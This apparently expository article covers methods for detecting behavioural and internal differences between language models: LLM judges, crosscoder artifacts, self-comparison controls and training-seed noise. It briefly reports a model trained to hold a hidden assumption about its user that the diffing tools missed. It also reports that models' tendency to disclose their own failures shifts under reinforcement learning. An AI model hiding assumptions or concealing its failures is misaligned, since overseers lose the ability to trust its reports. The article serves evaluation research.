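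Kempf and colleagues confirmed some differences without a judge. They counted Markdown tables in responses from two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and found that the share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent. The judge had detected greater table use on a similar share of the new prompts, 11.4 per cent.

In another test, both tools missed a planted difference. Researchers had trained a model to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. The tools instead reported that the model's answers were shorter and less detailed. These were real side effects of the training, but a developer might have mistaken them for the only changes. The assumption rarely affected the responses to these prompts, so a tool that examines only responses had almost no evidence of it.

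A self-comparison would be useful here because the judge receives both responses at once. If the judge tends to choose the first response, and the order isn't shuffled, accuracy could be well above 50 per cent even when both responses come from the same model. In Pope and colleagues' tool, the scorer receives one response at a time, so this error can't occur.

### When a shared feature looks exclusive

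Tools that compare internal activity can be wrong in another way. A crosscoder is a network that learns one list of features for two models. Each feature has a strength f, which depends on the text, and a separate direction for each model. The feature's contribution to a model's activity is its strength multiplied by that model's direction. If one model's direction has a length near zero, researchers usually conclude that the feature exists only in the other model.

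The standard training method adds a penalty, called an L1 penalty, to keep the features sparse:

λ f (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

Here ‖d_A‖ and ‖d_B‖ are the lengths of the two directions, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In a simplified case with f = 1, a direction whose true length is s ends up with a length of s − λ, or 0 if λ is larger than s. Suppose λ is 0.2 and a feature has a true length of 1 in a chat model and 0.15 in the base model it came from. The crosscoder then learns lengths of 0.8 and 0. The feature looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has a weaker version of it.

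The crosscoder can also split a feature that both models share equally, because the penalty does not favour the correct description, one shared feature, over two separate ones. A shared feature with a length of 1 in each model has a penalty of 2λ. Two separate features, one per model, have a penalty of λ each, which gives the same total.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Dumas, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that crosscoders can mistakenly label a shared feature as exclusive to one model. The paper introduces a test called Latent Scaling, which measures whether a feature labelled this way is also present in the other model. It also recommends a different training method, BatchTopK, which limits how many features can be active at once. This discourages the crosscoder from splitting a shared feature in two, because the two copies would use up more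 of that limit than a single feature. Crosscoders trained with BatchTopK made the error less often and found more features that were truly specific to the chat model.

The problem isn't fully solved. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, points out that further training can rotate a feature's direction without changing what the feature represents. Current methods can't distinguish a rotated feature from a new one, so the survey advises treating features that seem exclusive to one model as hypotheses.

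Barez and colleagues also describe a procedure with built-in controls. Researchers start with a sparse autoencoder for the base model and adapt it in stages, first to the base model's activity on the new training data, then to the fine-tuned model's activity on the old data, and finally to the fine-tuned model's activity on the new data. A feature that appears in the first stage can't be evidence that the model has changed, because only the data has changed at that point. Only features that first appear in the last stage are likely to come from fine-tuning.

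### Comparing a model with itself

An exact copy of a deterministic driving policy never disagrees with the original, but a language model usually picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so it gives different answers to the same prompt. Comparing a language model with itself therefore produces many differences that a tool could misread, all due to sampling noise. Any claim that the two sets of responses in such a comparison come from different models is false.

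The tester can create a similar control from existing data by shuffling labels. *Measured or Real?* (2026) did this for benchmark scores, randomly reassigning the models' scores on each question to model names so that no model was truly better than another. It repeated the shuffle 200 times for each of four benchmarks. Between 5 and 7 per cent of the shuffles produced at least one false difference, close to the intended 5 per cent.

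A diffing tool could use the same approach by randomly swapping the two models' responses to each prompt and rerunning the whole analysis. This needs no new responses, but it can't reveal faults in how the original ones were collected. If one model had a stricter length limit, shuffling would spread its truncated answers across both groups. Running the same model on both sides of the software would expose the different limits.

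Comparing a model with itself only partly tests a crosscoder. Two identical models have every feature at the same strength, so the penalty can't erase a weaker version of a feature from just one of them, but it could still split a shared feature in two. Comparing two slightly different checkpoints would test for both errors.

### What a retrained copy adds

A self-comparison can't show whether a real difference came from the change the developer is studying. Suppose a developer trains a model with a new reward and finds that it refuses more requests than the old model. Fresh responses confirm the difference. But training again with the old reward and a different seed might also have produced a model that refuses more. Comparing two models trained the same way except for the seed shows how much difference to expect from training noise.

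| Comparison | What can differ | What a reported difference means |
|---|---|---|
| A model with itself | Random choice of words | The tool has made an error |
| Nearby checkpoints | Also a few training updates | The difference may be real but short-lived |
| Two copies trained with different seeds | Also chance throughout training | The difference may be real, but the recipe doesn't explain it |

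Published tests of diffing tools on retrained copies of a model are hard to find. Pope and colleagues drew new responses from the same models in their repeated runs, so the close agreement between runs is little evidence about the effect of training noise.

Noise during reinforcement learning can affect comparisons between checkpoints. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) tracked scores on a 19-item test during two training runs. Every checkpoint passed at least 14 items and the best passed at least 18, but scores rose and fell between nearby checkpoints. A tool that compared two of them might correctly report that one was better at editing code, but a little more training could reverse the result.

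*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) isolates the effect of chance more precisely. It restores a partly trained model to an exact earlier state, including the training schedule and the random number generators, and continues training in the same data order. Continuations that use the same random numbers produce the same model, which confirms that the restoration works. Continuations that use different random numbers show what chance alone can change. The study finds that a model's tendency to disclose its own failures is unstable under reinforcement learning, so a change in this trait after a single run is weak evidence about the reward.

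Other effects are more consistent. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found that independent reinforcement learning runs from the same base model tend to improve on the same problems. A tool might therefore be reliable about which problems a model has learned to solve but unreliable about how the model behaves when it fails, so a tester would need to measure training noise separately for each kind of claim.

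*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) shows how to report a behavioural difference together with this noise. It compares two versions of a model, one whose pretraining ended with web text and one whose pretraining ended with safety-related text. Both were then trained to find greatest common divisors, using three seeds, and reached similar accuracy (59.4 and 58.7 per cent). But the web version's refusal rate fell by 16.9 ± 2.8 percentage points, while the safety version's fell by 6.1 ± 3.3.

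If the ± figures are standard deviations, two copies of the web version trained with different seeds would typically differ by about 3 points in refusals. A tool that attributed a gap of that size to a change in the training recipe could easily be wrong. The gap between the two versions was much larger, at 10.8 ± 1.0 points. If the seeds had affected each version independently, the spread of this gap would have been about 4 points instead of 1.0. The smaller spread suggests that a given seed tended to shift both versions in the same direction, so comparing them seed by seed removed much of the training noise.
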